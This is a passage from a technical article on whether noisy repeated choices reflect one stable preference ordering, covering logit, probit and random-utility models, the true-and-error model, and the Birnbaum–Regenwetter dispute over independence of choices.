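# Testing Whether Noisy Choices Over Time Reflect One Stable Preference Ordering

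## What it means for noisy choices to share one preference ordering

A preference ordering is a ranking of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Much of economics and decision theory assumes that a chooser has one and that choices reveal it. But someone who faces the same two options many times will often choose each of them some of the time, and the proportions may change between sessions, or with the deadline or the wording of the question. Economists, psychologists and, lately, people who study language models therefore need a way to tell whether a single ranking, or a single set of utilities, underlies the choice frequencies observed across these sessions or conditions.

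A chooser who picks option a over option b in 60 of 100 trials one month and 75 of 100 the next may not have changed at all. If the trials are independent and the underlying chance is the same in both months, a gap of 15 or more occurs about 3% of the time. If the change is real, the chooser may have come to like option a more or option b less. Alternatively, the chooser's tastes may have stayed the same while the choices became less erratic, or the chooser may have two moods, one favouring each option, and now be more often in the one that favours option a. Each of these explanations of a real change fits both numbers perfectly, and even a million more trials with the same pair would not distinguish them, a problem statisticians call a failure of identification.

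### Terms and models

A period is one time point or condition in which someone collects choices: a month, a deadline, a wording, a method of asking. The choice probability P_t(a,b) is the chance that the chooser picks a from the pair {a, b} in period t, and the observed frequency estimates it. The log-odds put the same information on a scale that is symmetric around zero:

L_t(a,b) = ln[P_t(a,b) / P_t(b,a)]

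Sixty per cent gives log-odds of 0.41, 75% gives 1.10, an even split gives zero.

The usual rule for deriving an ordering from choice probabilities appears in Davidson and Marschak's *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). Option a is "stochastically preferred" to b if the subject chooses a more than half the time but not always. Choosing a exactly half the time is stochastic indifference, and always choosing it is absolute preference. By this rule, a ranks above b in both months of the example. The rule yields an ordering only if the majority choices do not form a cycle, which conditions of stochastic transitivity, in weaker and stronger forms, exclude. Davidson and Marschak knew that inconsistency could also be attributed to the subject's error, or to the analyst's treating two different options as the same (such as a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes). One can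 also count every reversal as indifference, but they thought this would probably leave indifference everywhere.

A utility function assigns numbers to options. It is ordinal if only the order of the numbers has meaning, so that any increasing transformation of it serves equally well. It is cardinal if differences between the numbers also have meaning, so that only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, divide economists' traditional objection to cardinal utility into separate claims: that utility merely represents preference, that preference merely ranks options, and that choice shows an observer only the ranking. On that view, behaviour could never reveal that a person's preference for hot chocolate over coffee is stronger than their preference for tea over herbal tea. The economist R. G.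 D. Allen wrote in 1935 that only introspection, or asking people about theirs, could support such a comparison.

A single choice of chocolate over coffee shows only which one the person ranks higher. But if they choose chocolate over coffee 95 times in 100, and tea over herbal tea only 60 times in 100, that looks like evidence that the first preference is stronger. Davidson and Marschak made this idea a definition: u is a utility function if P(a,b), the probability of choosing a over b, is at least P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). They recognized that this fails when choices are certain. People always take six cents over five, and always take a large sum over nothing, so the definition would make those two differences in utility equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". Their theory therefore covers only sets of options in which no choice is certain. Less extreme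 cases are also a problem, because a person may choose consistently merely because the options are easy to compare, rather than because they are far apart in value.

The logit model is the commonest way to turn utilities into probabilities:

L_t(a,b) = [u(a) − u(b)] / λ_t

Here λ_t is the noise level in period t, and more noise brings every choice closer to a coin toss. For a larger menu, the probability of a is e^(u(a)/λ_t) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. Multiplying every utility and every noise level by the same number changes no probability, so only the ratio of noise levels between periods is meaningful. The choices in the example fit two explanations equally well. Either utilities stayed fixed and the noise level in the second month was 37% of its level in the first, or the noise stayed fixed and the utility difference grew 2.7-fold.

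The probit model replaces the logit curve with the cumulative normal distribution Φ:

P_t(a,b) = Φ([u(a) − u(b)] / σ_t)

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. The two curves are close. If the chooser picks a over b 75% of the time and b over c 75% of the time, logit predicts a over c 90% of the time and probit 91%, and it would take thousands of trials to see the difference. The spacing of the utilities does depend on the curve, however. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function "relatively cardinal" when its differences are fixed only for a given format of representation. They introduce the term for expected utility, but it suits logit utilities just as well.

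Both models belong to a wider family. In a random utility model the chooser draws a utility function U from a fixed distribution at each choice and then takes the best option by that draw:

P(a,A) = Pr[U(a) > U(b) for every other b in the menu A]

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, write the logit model as U(a) = u(a) + λε(a), where the errors ε are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution. Every draw of U ranks the options, so a random utility model like this one is a mixture of orderings, in which each ranking has some probability. A chooser with a 60% chance of drawing a ranking that puts a above b will choose a over b 60% of the time.

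### Four hypotheses about several periods

"The preference is stable" can mean at least four things. The strictest reading in terms of observable behaviour is equal probabilities, meaning that every P_t(a,b) is the same in every period. Under the common scale hypothesis, the probabilities can change, but one utility function u fits all periods and only the noise level varies. Under the common ordering hypothesis, only the ranking of the options must stay the same, and the gaps between them can widen or narrow. Under the unchanging mixture hypothesis, one set of orderings with fixed weights generates the choices in every period.

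One pair of options is not enough to distinguish a common scale from a common ordering, but three pairs are. Suppose that in month one the chooser picks a over b 60% of the time, b over c 60%, and a over c 69%, which fits the logit model. The following possible choice rates for month two also fit the model.

| Second month | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 60% | 69% |
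| Common scale, less noise | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Common ordering, no common scale | 75% | 55% | 79% |
| A different ordering | 75% | 40% | 67% |

In the common-scale row, all three log-odds rise by a factor of 2.7. In the next row, the log-odds of a over b rise by the same factor, but those of b over c fall by half. A single change in noise would multiply both by the same factor, so the utility differences must have changed relative to each other. In the last row, c now ranks above b.

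If the logit model holds within each period, equal probabilities imply a common scale, and a common scale implies a common ordering. The first implication holds because the same utilities and noise level can produce the equal log-odds in every period. The second holds because dividing a utility difference by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The table shows that neither converse holds.

An unchanging mixture of orderings entails equal choice probabilities over time if the chooser draws a fresh ordering for every trial. (A chooser who draws one ordering a month and keeps to it could pick a every time in May and never in June, even though the mixture is the same.) Whether an unchanging mixture entails anything about a single ordering depends on the logit assumption. Without that assumption, the mixture could give equal weight to three transitive rankings: a over b over c, b over c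 over a, and c over a over b. The chooser would then pick a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. Even if these probabilities never changed, no single ordering would agree with the majority choices, and so no utility scale would either.

Equal probabilities do not show that there is a single ordering. With only one pair of options, a and b, a steady 60% rate of choosing a could come from a chooser with one ranking and some noise, a chooser who alternates between two rankings, or a population in which 60% of people always choose a and the rest always choose b.

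Finding the same choice probabilities in two periods does not show that the mixture of rankings is unchanged either. Suppose that in month one half the draws rank the options abc, from best to worst, and half rank them cba. In month two, half rank them bca and half acb. Every pair splits evenly in both months, although the months have no ranking in common. Offering all three options at once would expose the change, since b is never the favourite in month one and c never is in month two. With four options, however, two different mixtures can give the same choice probabilities from every possible menu. An even mixture of abcd and badc does so with an even mixture of abdc and bacd. The two mixtures differ only in whether preferring a to b goes together with preferring c to d, which cannot be detected when each question is answered from a separate draw.

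The common scale and the unchanging mixture are both plausible meanings of stability, but they conflict whenever the noise level changes. Under the random utility version of the logit model, u is the same in both months of the table's common-scale row, but the share of draws that rank the options a, b, c rises from 28% to 52%. From these numbers, one analyst would report a fixed preference with less noise, and another would report a shift in the distribution of preferences. Choosing between these interpretations requires specifying what the randomness is.

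### What the randomness might be

The oldest everyday explanation is that the chooser has a ranking but sometimes fails to act on it, through haste or inattention. A stable preference is then a fixed u, or at least a fixed ordering, and the move from 60 to 75 may reflect only greater care. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a similar standard practice in discrete choice analysis, the branch of statistics that models how people pick from menus. It treats utility as a lasting trait and the disturbances as dependent on the conditions of the experiment. The index t need not represent time. In some of the work they cite, it distinguishes between locations, or between what people say they intend to buy and what they do buy.

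Their own interest is in a chooser who is still learning. The values u are fixed, but the chooser knows them only imperfectly and gathers noisy information until a deadline t arrives. The model has one more ingredient, an initial bias α, which is a pull towards an option that needs no deliberation. For a pair, the log-odds become

L_t(a,b) = [u(a) − u(b)] / λ(t) + α(a) − α(b)

where λ(t) is the cost of processing a unit of information in the time allowed. Their illustration is food. A shopper with no time goes by habit, or by what is plain on the package, such as price and brand. One with longer to decide also takes in the origin and the nutrition facts. If λ(t) falls as the deadline lengthens, bias alone settles an instant choice, and with unlimited time the shopper always picks a best option. The paper's central theorem says which patterns of choice across deadlines are compatible with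 one u. Among them is the requirement that if the evidence for a over b is stronger than the evidence for c over d at one deadline, it is stronger at every other.

On the learning view, a stable preference is a fixed set of values that choices approach as information accumulates. Majority choices can misrepresent those values. Suppose brand a gives a shopper one more unit of utility than brand b, but b is familiar and has a bias of half a unit in its favour. The shopper picks a 44% of the time at a noise level of 4 and 62% of the time at a noise level of 1. Anyone who infers the ordering from the majority choice will conclude that the shopper's preference reversed, although the utilities did not change. A common scale therefore implies a common ordering of observed majority choices only when there is no bias.

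A person's preferences may themselves fluctuate, as in a model the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1995. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, states its central assumption that each individual has a set of orderings and a probability distribution over the set, and makes each decision using an ordering drawn at random from that distribution. Under this model, no draw is a mistake and no single ordering is the person's real one, so a stable preference can only be a stable distribution. Braga applied the model to preference reversal, the finding that people often choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. Some distributions over orderings do produce the lopsided pattern that experimenters observe, though Braga thought them hard to justify. Choices and prices can therefore disagree systematically while the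 underlying distribution stays the same, which matters for any comparison between methods of asking people about their preferences.

Finally, the chooser may randomise on purpose. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models an agent with fixed preferences over lotteries who randomises to get the best lottery the menu allows. A person who chooses option *a* 60% of the time might then prefer a 60–40 mix to either option for certain. The ranking of lotteries stays fixed in this model, so a move to 75% would reflect a change in preferences or circumstances rather than error.

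Every random utility model satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability of choosing an option already there. This holds because an existing option that is best in the larger menu is also best in the smaller one. The model's deliberate randomiser necessarily violates regularity because options in the menu complement one another, so this kind of randomisation can be detected in choice frequencies. The other readings are much harder to separate by frequencies, since a slip of the hand, a noisy signal about a fixed value and a passing mood can all produce exactly the same logit probabilities. An investigator who calls λ "noise" is therefore choosing an interpretation that the formula alone cannot justify.

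### Where the models came from

Psychologists used choice frequencies for measurement well before economists did. Davidson and Marschak trace the method to Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics. They repeat an adage of the field that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people always or never notice them.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave the idea the form that later became the probit model. Observers who compare the same two weights or handwriting specimens on different occasions do not always give the same verdict, and Thurstone concluded that the inner response to each specimen fluctuates. His law is

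S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, x₁₂ is the normal deviate that corresponds to the observed proportion, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each response fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. A generous mood, for instance, may raise both specimens at once. In the simplest version, his Case V, the fluctuations are equal and uncorrelated, and the distance is 1.4142 times x₁₂. Sixty per cent then puts two specimens 0.36 units apart, and 75% puts them 0.95 apart.

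Thurstone recognized what is now called the identification problem. If every pair has its own correlation, each new observation adds an unknown and the problem has no solution. With one correlation for the whole series, the smallest soluble case has five specimens, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. He also stated that the normal curve was part of his definition of the scale. As a check, he proposed comparing the scale values obtained from the fluctuations of one specimen with those obtained from another, which should agree.

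Economists came to the study of noisy choice through experiments on gambling. In the late 1940s, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee ran an experiment at Harvard with small bets for real money, reported in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951). Their subjects did not choose consistently, so they counted a subject as indifferent between two options when the subject chose each half the time. They used choice probabilities as a practical device, not as part of the axioms of the theory they were testing.

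Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) and Davidson and Marschak's paper of the same year state their axioms in terms of choice probabilities. The key requirement in both is the quadruple condition: if P(a,b), the probability of choosing a over b, is at least P(c,d), then P(a,c) is at least P(b,d). Given a rich enough set of options, this condition is sufficient for a cardinal utility function whose differences are ordered the same way as the choice probabilities, without assuming that those probabilities follow a logit or normal curve.

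The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from the assumption that the odds of choosing a over b do not depend on which other options are available. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, Block and Marschak (1959) studied the mixture model, asking which sets of choice probabilities could come from some distribution over orderings. Jean-Claude Falmagne answered the question for finite sets of options in 1978.

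### The order of work

An investigator comparing several periods should first choose which hypothesis to test, because different uses require different hypotheses. A common ordering is enough for deciding which option to supply. Weighing a large gain on one choice against a small loss on another requires a common scale, and forecasting from last month's frequencies assumes equal probabilities across periods.

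The investigator then needs repeated choices within each period, over at least three options. Before running any test, the investigator should check that the repetitions are independent. If a chooser remembers the first answer and repeats it 99 times, the data contain only one independent observation, but the usual formulas will count a hundred.

The next step is to test the ordering. If it fails and there is no initial bias, the common scale fails too and needs no separate test. If the ordering holds, the investigator can test the common scale by checking whether the log-odds of all pairs grow or shrink by the same factor from one period to another. Whatever the result, the last step is to look for other processes that could have produced it, such as a bias towards the familiar option, a mixture whose weights have changed, or a different group of people taking part in the second month.

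## Collecting repeated choices and checking their independence

### How many repetitions, and how far apart

Suppose a chooser picks option a over option b 60% of the time in the long run. An investigator who wants an 80% chance of ruling out an even split, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, needs about 194 independent choices:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

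The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a true rate of 75% would take only 29 choices, and detecting 55% would take 783. Distinguishing a rate of 60% in one month from 75% in the next takes about 152 choices in each month.

Experiments on people usually use far fewer repetitions. In a 1969 study of choices between gambles, the psychologist Amos Tversky showed each of ten pairs 20 times, and later researchers used the same number. With 20 choices, the test above would fail to detect a true rate of 60% about 87% of the time.

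The repetitions also have to be far enough apart that people do not recall their last answer. Tversky spread 400 choices over five weekly sessions and made half of them irrelevant "distractor" pairs. *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) describes a later version by Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, in which 18 participants made 800 choices each in one sitting. The computer rotated through two sets of cash gambles, a set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks, and a set of distractors, so that a pair could not return for at least 24 trials.

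Whether such fillers work has to be tested. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, doubted that three filler trials between repetitions, or even 75, would guarantee independence.

The spacing of repeated choices can also change what people want to choose. *Repeated Choice* (Lu and Saito, 2019) analyses a person who decides every day between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. If this person thinks only of today, the long-run frequency of the safe choice equals the probability of being risk-averse on a given day. But a forward-looking person who likes uncertainty to be resolved early will gamble more often as the repetitions come closer together, because a bad result today can still be followed by a good one tomorrow. The effect disappears under standard additive expected utility. Where the effect exists, the same tastes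 can produce different choice frequencies in two periods with different schedules, so an investigator should keep the schedule the same in every period.

Experimenters often pay for only one choice, picked at random, so that winnings do not accumulate. Giving different answers when the same choice is repeated then amounts to a lottery between the options, which gives anyone who likes to randomise a reason to vary their answers. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or they might change what people prefer. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) proposes randomly assigning people to different stakes and estimating errors and preferences separately.

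That separation requires asking each question at least twice within a block, a short run of trials that the analyst treats as one period. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) call repeats within a block "replications" and repeats in different blocks "repetitions". Between blocks, the person may have learned something or changed their mind. Swapping the positions of the options between replications helps detect inattentive responding. Someone who keeps pressing the same button will then contradict themselves every time, and someone who presses at random will agree with themselves half the time. In his 2021 experiment, Birnbaum set aside two of the 24 students because their agreement within blocks was only 51% and 54%.

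However, high agreement does not prove that a person understood the task. Two other students in that experiment agreed with themselves 99% of the time, yet on every check trial they chose a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative. They seem to have followed a rule of choosing the gamble with the narrower range of prizes.

An investigator can also question many people briefly instead of one person at length. A group study needs only two answers per person to each question, but the investigator cannot use it to distinguish people who hold different stable preferences from people who each waver. Questioning one person repeatedly avoids this problem but requires a lot of data. Ten pairs of options allow 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and 20 repetitions provide only 20 observations.

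### People who vary their answers on purpose

Memory and filler questions matter less if people vary their answers even when they know that the question is the same. In 2017 the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva had people choose between the same lotteries several times. Some repeats were far apart and unannounced. For others, the experimenters told people that they would see the same question three times in a row.

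Adamo and Coricelli report in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* that people's answers varied in both conditions of Agranov and Ortoleva's study, and that variation in one condition was correlated with variation in the other. When people answered the same question three times in a row, they took much longer over the first answer than the other two, as if they had formed a plan and then carried it out. Agranov and Ortoleva took this as evidence of deliberate randomisation, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues had modelled. Forgetting is unlikely to explain why people changed their answers within a few seconds.

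Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment while recording the path of the computer mouse. They placed the two lotteries on opposite sides of the screen and measured conflict during the decision by the area between the mouse's path and a straight line to the chosen lottery. They found variation in 84% of participants when repeats were distant and in 65% when they were consecutive. Variation was most common in questions with difficult trade-offs, but with distant repeats, 24% of participants also varied on questions where one lottery was better in every respect.

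The conflict measure fell sharply after the first of three consecutive answers, which is consistent with people planning their answers at the start. When the repeats were far apart, the measure stayed level, although response times fell. The researchers took the level conflict measure as a sign that people balance their answers across trials. That inference is weaker, because someone whose choices were equally noisy at every presentation would also produce a level average. Everyone also completed the distant repeats first, so practice may explain part of the difference between the conditions.

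Deliberate balancing would be detectable in the data. Someone who plans to choose a twice and b once in three trials chooses a 67% of the time, and two of the three possible pairs of their answers disagree, also 67%. If the choices were independent with the same frequency, only 44% of pairs would disagree on average. Someone with a settled preference in each session contradicts themselves less often than independent choices would.

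### What pooling assumes

Using the frequency of option a in a set of answers to estimate a single choice probability assumes that the answers are independent and identically distributed (iid). "Identically distributed" means that the probability of choosing a stays the same throughout. "Independent" means that, once the probabilities are known, earlier answers to this or any other question don't help predict the next one.

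*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) gives a hypothetical example of a person who answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks. They choose one option both times in each of the first eight blocks, and the other option both times in each of the last twelve. Across all 40 answers, the second option's frequency is 60%, which looks like a weak preference, even though the person strongly preferred one option and then switched to strongly preferring the other. If the choices were independent at that rate, the two answers would differ in 48% of blocks (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), but this person's answers match in every block.

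Dependence between choices can hide cycles as well as make the margin of error wrong. In another of his examples, a person chooses a over b, b over c and c over a in eight blocks, and the reverse cycle in the other twelve. No ranking fits the choices in any block. Yet each pairwise frequency is 40% or 60%, which a mixture of rankings could also produce. Detecting the cycles requires looking at the answers within each block together.

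### The true-and-error model

The true-and-error model separates changes of preference from errors. It assumes that the chooser has one true preference within each block, and that this preference is for option *a* in a share *p* of blocks. It also assumes that each answer departs from the true preference with probability *e*, below one half, and that errors are independent of each other and of the preference. Errors may come from misreading, misremembering, faulty weighing or pressing the wrong key.

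When a question appears twice in a block, there are four possible outcomes:

| Answers | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, a | p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e² |
| a, b | p(1 − e)e + (1 − p)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e) |
| b, a | e(1 − e) |
| b, b | pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)² |

Adding the first two rows gives the choice probability:

P(a,b) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Adding the middle two gives the rate of reversals within a block:

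r = 2e(1 − e)

The share p has dropped out of the second formula because a reversal takes exactly one error, whichever option the chooser truly prefers. The reversal rate therefore gives e on its own, and the choice frequency then gives p:

e = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2

p = [P(a,b) − e] / (1 − 2e)

Now take two people who each choose a 60% of the time. One contradicts themselves in 18% of blocks, the other in 48%.

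| | 18% reversals | 48% reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate e | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Share of blocks p in which a is truly preferred | 0.625 | 1 |
| Chooses a both times | 51% | 36% |
| Chooses b both times | 31% | 16% |
| Log-odds of a in a block where a is preferred | 2.20 | 0.41 |

Under the model, the first person's preference changed between blocks, while the second person has one fixed preference and a lot of noise. An analyst who fits the logit model to the pooled frequency would assign both people log-odds of 0.41 and conclude that both slightly prefer a. This is correct for the second person, but the first has a fairly strong preference in every block, and its direction varies.

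In this model, repeating a question within a block adds less information than asking it in a new block. If the first person's preference is drawn afresh for each block, two answers in the same block have a correlation of 0.625 (which equals p only by coincidence). For estimating the frequency, 194 answers are then worth about 119 independent ones if collected two to a block, but only 29 if collected ten to a block. Estimating the reversal rate also takes plenty of blocks. With 30 blocks, an observed rate of 18% has a standard error of seven percentage points.

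Both estimates rest on assumptions that we cannot check with this small table. The 48% reversal rate is equally consistent with a person who never errs but draws a new preference on every trial, preferring a 60% of the time. The 18% rate is consistent with a person who has one fixed preference and an error rate of 0.4, if on 62.5% of second askings they remember their first answer and copy it. With four outcomes and two parameters, we can test only whether "a then b" is as common as "b then a", and copying leaves the two equally common. A reversal rate above 50%, which deliberate balancing can produce, would also rule the model out. Because this test cannot detect copying, fillers within the block are as important as fillers between blocks.

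The true-and-error model fits group data well. Birnbaum reanalysed an experiment in which 327 people each answered ten questions twice. On one question, 181 chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. If the two answers were independent, about 146 people would have switched. The true-and-error model fits these data with an error rate of 0.12 and 72% of people truly preferring the safer gamble. Across the ten questions, the chi-square statistic was at least 76 for independence and at most 3.72 for the true-and-error model, against a critical value of 6.63. In group data, however, p is the share of people who hold a preference, and few would expect everyone in a group to have the same tastes. The poor fit of independence therefore shows that people differ, but it is no evidence that any of them changed their preferences.

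Error rates also differ between people. Of the 327 people, 183 reversed their choice on at most one question in ten, and their estimated error rates ranged from 0 to 0.04. The estimated rates for the other 144 ranged from 0.09 to 0.32.

The test becomes more demanding with three pairs of options, each asked twice per block. There are 64 possible sets of answers, and the model must fit their frequencies using eight shares, one for each combination of true preferences, and three error rates. That leaves 53 degrees of freedom. The analyst can then test whether explaining the data requires any true cycles, which is related to the conditions of stochastic transitivity.

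The error rates can differ between pairs and need not follow from differences in utility, whereas in the logit model they do. In the 2021 paper, Birnbaum defends this flexibility with a familiar counterexample. A person torn between a trip to Paris and one to Rome will always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome, yet may remain torn between Rome plus a dollar and Paris. Because of this flexibility, an error rate no longer measures strength of preference, so a test for a common utility scale cannot rely on this model alone.

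### The dispute over independence

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober asked whether a mixture of rankings could produce each person's choice frequencies, and for 17 of their 18 participants the data did not rule it out. Their statistical test treated a person's 20 answers to each pair of options as independent and identically distributed. Birnbaum objected in 2011 that nobody had checked this assumption. If it held, agreement between two rounds of answers should not depend on how far apart in time they were. He compared each of the 20 rounds with every other and found that, for 15 of the 18 people, rounds further apart agreed less.

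The following year he published two permutation tests. Both use a table of one person's answers, with a row for each round and a column for each pair of options, and count the answers that differ between every two rows. One test uses the correlation between this count and how far apart the two rounds were. The other uses the variance of the count, which will be large if the person switches between whole rankings, because some pairs of rows will then be nearly identical and others nearly opposite. The analyst shuffles each column separately, thousands of times, to find out what chance alone would produce. Shuffling keeps every choice frequency the same but removes any connection between answers.

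His most striking evidence came from experiments with Jeffrey Bahra on 136 people. Birnbaum reports that 18 of them reversed their answers to all 20 questions between at least one pair of blocks, and that one person reversed all 60 answers across three sets. If responses were iid, the chance of reversing all 20 answers between two given blocks would be at most (1/2)^20, or less than one in a million. Even with 500 pairs of blocks per person, only about 0.06 of the 136 people would be expected to show such a reversal.

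Cha and colleagues, who included Regenwetter, replied with a different test, taken from Smith and Batchelder (2008), that counts how often a person's answer to one pair changes from one presentation to the next. In 20 iid presentations with choice probability θ, the expected number of changes is 38θ(1 − θ). They ran the test on 30 pairs for each of 18 people. Of the 540 results, 17 (about 3%) were significant, and they wrote that the data passed "with flying colors".

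They also questioned whether the permutation tests had the error rates that Birnbaum assumed. They simulated 3,000 iid data sets for each of several sets of choice probabilities. At a nominal 5% level, the variance test wrongly rejected iid in 4.2% to 5.6% of data sets, and the correlation test in 4.3% to 6.4%. For one simulated participant, relabelling every choice lowered the variance test's rate from 5.6% to 4.2%, though relabelling should not affect it. Birnbaum had also analysed only one of the three sets of gambles. When they analysed all three, no participant had significant results in every set, although the trials were interleaved. They could not make sense of a person's choices being independent on trials 1, 5 and 9 but not on trials 4, 8 and 12.

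Birnbaum replied that the Smith–Batchelder test examines each pair of options separately, so it cannot detect dependence between answers to different pairs. This objection is decisive when someone draws a fresh ranking for every round. Their answers to any single pair are independent across rounds, so they pass the test for every pair, even if one answer in a round is enough to predict all the others. The test also has little power to detect slow change. At θ = 0.5, independent answers would change an average of 9.5 times in 20 presentations, and the result is significant only if there are five or fewer changes.

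The critics' own figures make their criticism of the permutation tests' error rates look weak. Both statistics depend only on whether two answers differ, and relabelling doesn't change that, so the drop from 5.6% to 4.2% must be simulation error. The other discrepancies are too small to explain the results. In each of the three sets, five of the 18 participants had a significant correlation. Even at a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, the highest in the simulations, five or more would occur by chance in a given set only about 0.5% of the time. Over both tests and all three sets, 29 of 108 results were significant, compared with the five or six expected by chance.

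The failure to replicate within a person is also unsurprising. If a test detects a real violation a third of the time, it will detect all three violations in a person who violates independence in every set only once in 27 cases. The results show some consistency, since five people had a significant result in both cash sets, which looked much alike.

In a more convincing analysis, Cha and colleagues dropped the first four presentations of each pair, in case people had been warming up, and the mixture of rankings still fitted almost everyone. The number of significant permutation results in their table also fell from 29 to 13. Shorter records have less power, which could explain some of the drop, but much of the dependence between choices may have come from people settling into the task. That is a good reason to discard early trials, or at least to analyse the data with and without them.

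They also identified the weakest assumption of the true-and-error model, which is that preferences change only between blocks, even though the experimenter sets the block boundaries and the participant doesn't know about them. In the Regenwetter experiment, some pairs appeared twice before others had appeared once, so there were no clean blocks. If preferences could change at any moment and errors could depend on each other, the model would fit any data.

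Birnbaum replied that his critics had examined either a special case with one fixed preference, in which answers are indeed independent, or an unconstrained version that nobody had proposed. When each question is asked twice per block and errors are independent, data can contradict the model, and he gave examples in which they do. He accepted that the model is an approximation, since people might change their minds within a block. The Regenwetter data cannot show whether they did, because each question appeared only once per round.

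### Drift within a study

The true-and-error model estimates how often different preferences occur, but not the sequence in which they occur. Birnbaum and Wan add a process in which a person's tastes drift between blocks. In one of their examples, a person chooses among three gambles: a 50% chance of $100 (a), a 58% chance of $92 (b) and a 66% chance of $84 (c). One parameter governs how the person weighs probabilities. As it rises from 0.50 to 0.65 in steps of 0.05, the ranking changes from abc to bac, then bca, then cba. In each new block, the parameter has a 10% chance of moving one step in either direction where a step is available. Because the gambles are so evenly matched, a small change in this parameter can reverse every choice, which would explain the complete reversals.

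Drift makes a prediction that distinguishes it from other kinds of variation.

| What varies | Reversals within a block | Reversals between blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but errors | As many as iid predicts | The same at every gap |
| Preference redrawn on every trial | As many as iid predicts | The same at every gap |
| Preference redrawn for every block | Fewer | More than within blocks, the same at every gap |
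| Preference drifts | Fewer | Increase with the gap |

For the person with 60% choices and 18% reversals, suppose the preference switches from a to b after 3.75% of the blocks in which it favours a, and back after 6.25% of the others. These rates keep a preferred in 62.5% of blocks over the long run. The probability that answers g blocks apart disagree is then

r(g) = 0.48 − 0.30 × 0.9^g

This gives 18% within a block, 21% between neighbouring blocks, 30% at a gap of five blocks and 44% at a gap of twenty, approaching the 48% that independence would predict. An investigator who compared only distant blocks would find almost no dependence and might conclude that the person was merely noisy.

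Birnbaum's 2021 experiment tested the prediction on individuals. In April 2020, students chose online between gambles with three equally likely prizes. Each of the 12 choice problems appeared twice in each of 30 blocks, which the paper calls sessions, although students completed them all within two hours. Of the 22 students analyzed, 21 made more reversals between blocks that were further apart. The median correlation between reversals and distance was 0.79, and the correlation was significant at the 1% level for 15 students. Answers to the same problem disagreed 13.5% of the time within blocks and 18.1% of the time between them.

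One student showed the pattern clearly, giving varied answers and regularly contradicting themselves for about 21 blocks, then answering each question the same way every time in the last eight. At the other extreme, four students seemed to hold one set of preferences throughout. Most participants fell in between. The true-and-error model failed for three of the 22 participants, more than chance would explain.

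A positive correlation does not prove that preferences drifted, because a steady change in noise can also produce one. For example, a person with a single fixed preference might have an error rate that falls evenly from 0.3 to 0.1 as they get used to the task. Their answers would then disagree about 31% of the time between neighbouring blocks and 34% of the time between the first and last blocks.

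The size of the effect helps to distinguish the two explanations. With a fixed preference, the average difference between the between-block and within-block reversal rates is twice the variance of the error rate over blocks. To produce the difference of 4.6 percentage points in the 2021 experiment, error rates would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 15 points around an average of 10. People would have to answer almost perfectly in most blocks and close to randomly in the rest. As long as error rates stay below one half, changing noise also cannot raise the expected disagreement between two blocks above 50%, so it cannot account for the people who reversed all 20 answers. A change in their preference or in the rule they were following is a much better explanation, and that change happened within a single study rather than over months or years.

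## Testing for a common ordering

Davidson and Marschak rank option a above option b if the chooser picks a over b more than half the time. A common ordering then requires that the majority choice in each pair be the same in every period, and that the majority choices contain no cycles. If the share of times the chooser picks a over b falls from 95% to 51%, their ranking stays the same, but a further fall to 49% reverses it.

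### Telling a reversal from chance

Suppose someone picks a over b in 58 of 100 trials one month and 47 of 100 the next. This change in the majority is not evidence that the ordering changed. If the true rate were 52% in both months, the two frequencies would fall on opposite sides of 50 about 38% of the time. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of 0.12, so the rate may not have changed. It is also the wrong test for an ordering, since it would give a highly significant result if the frequency fell from 95 to 70, even though the person would still pick a more often than b.

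The null hypothesis should be that the pair does not change sides. The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a suitable test in 1985 for medical trials, where a treatment may help some groups of patients and harm others. To apply it to choices, the investigator first measures how far each frequency f_t, from n_t trials, lies from one half in standard errors:

z_t = 2√n_t × (f_t − ½)

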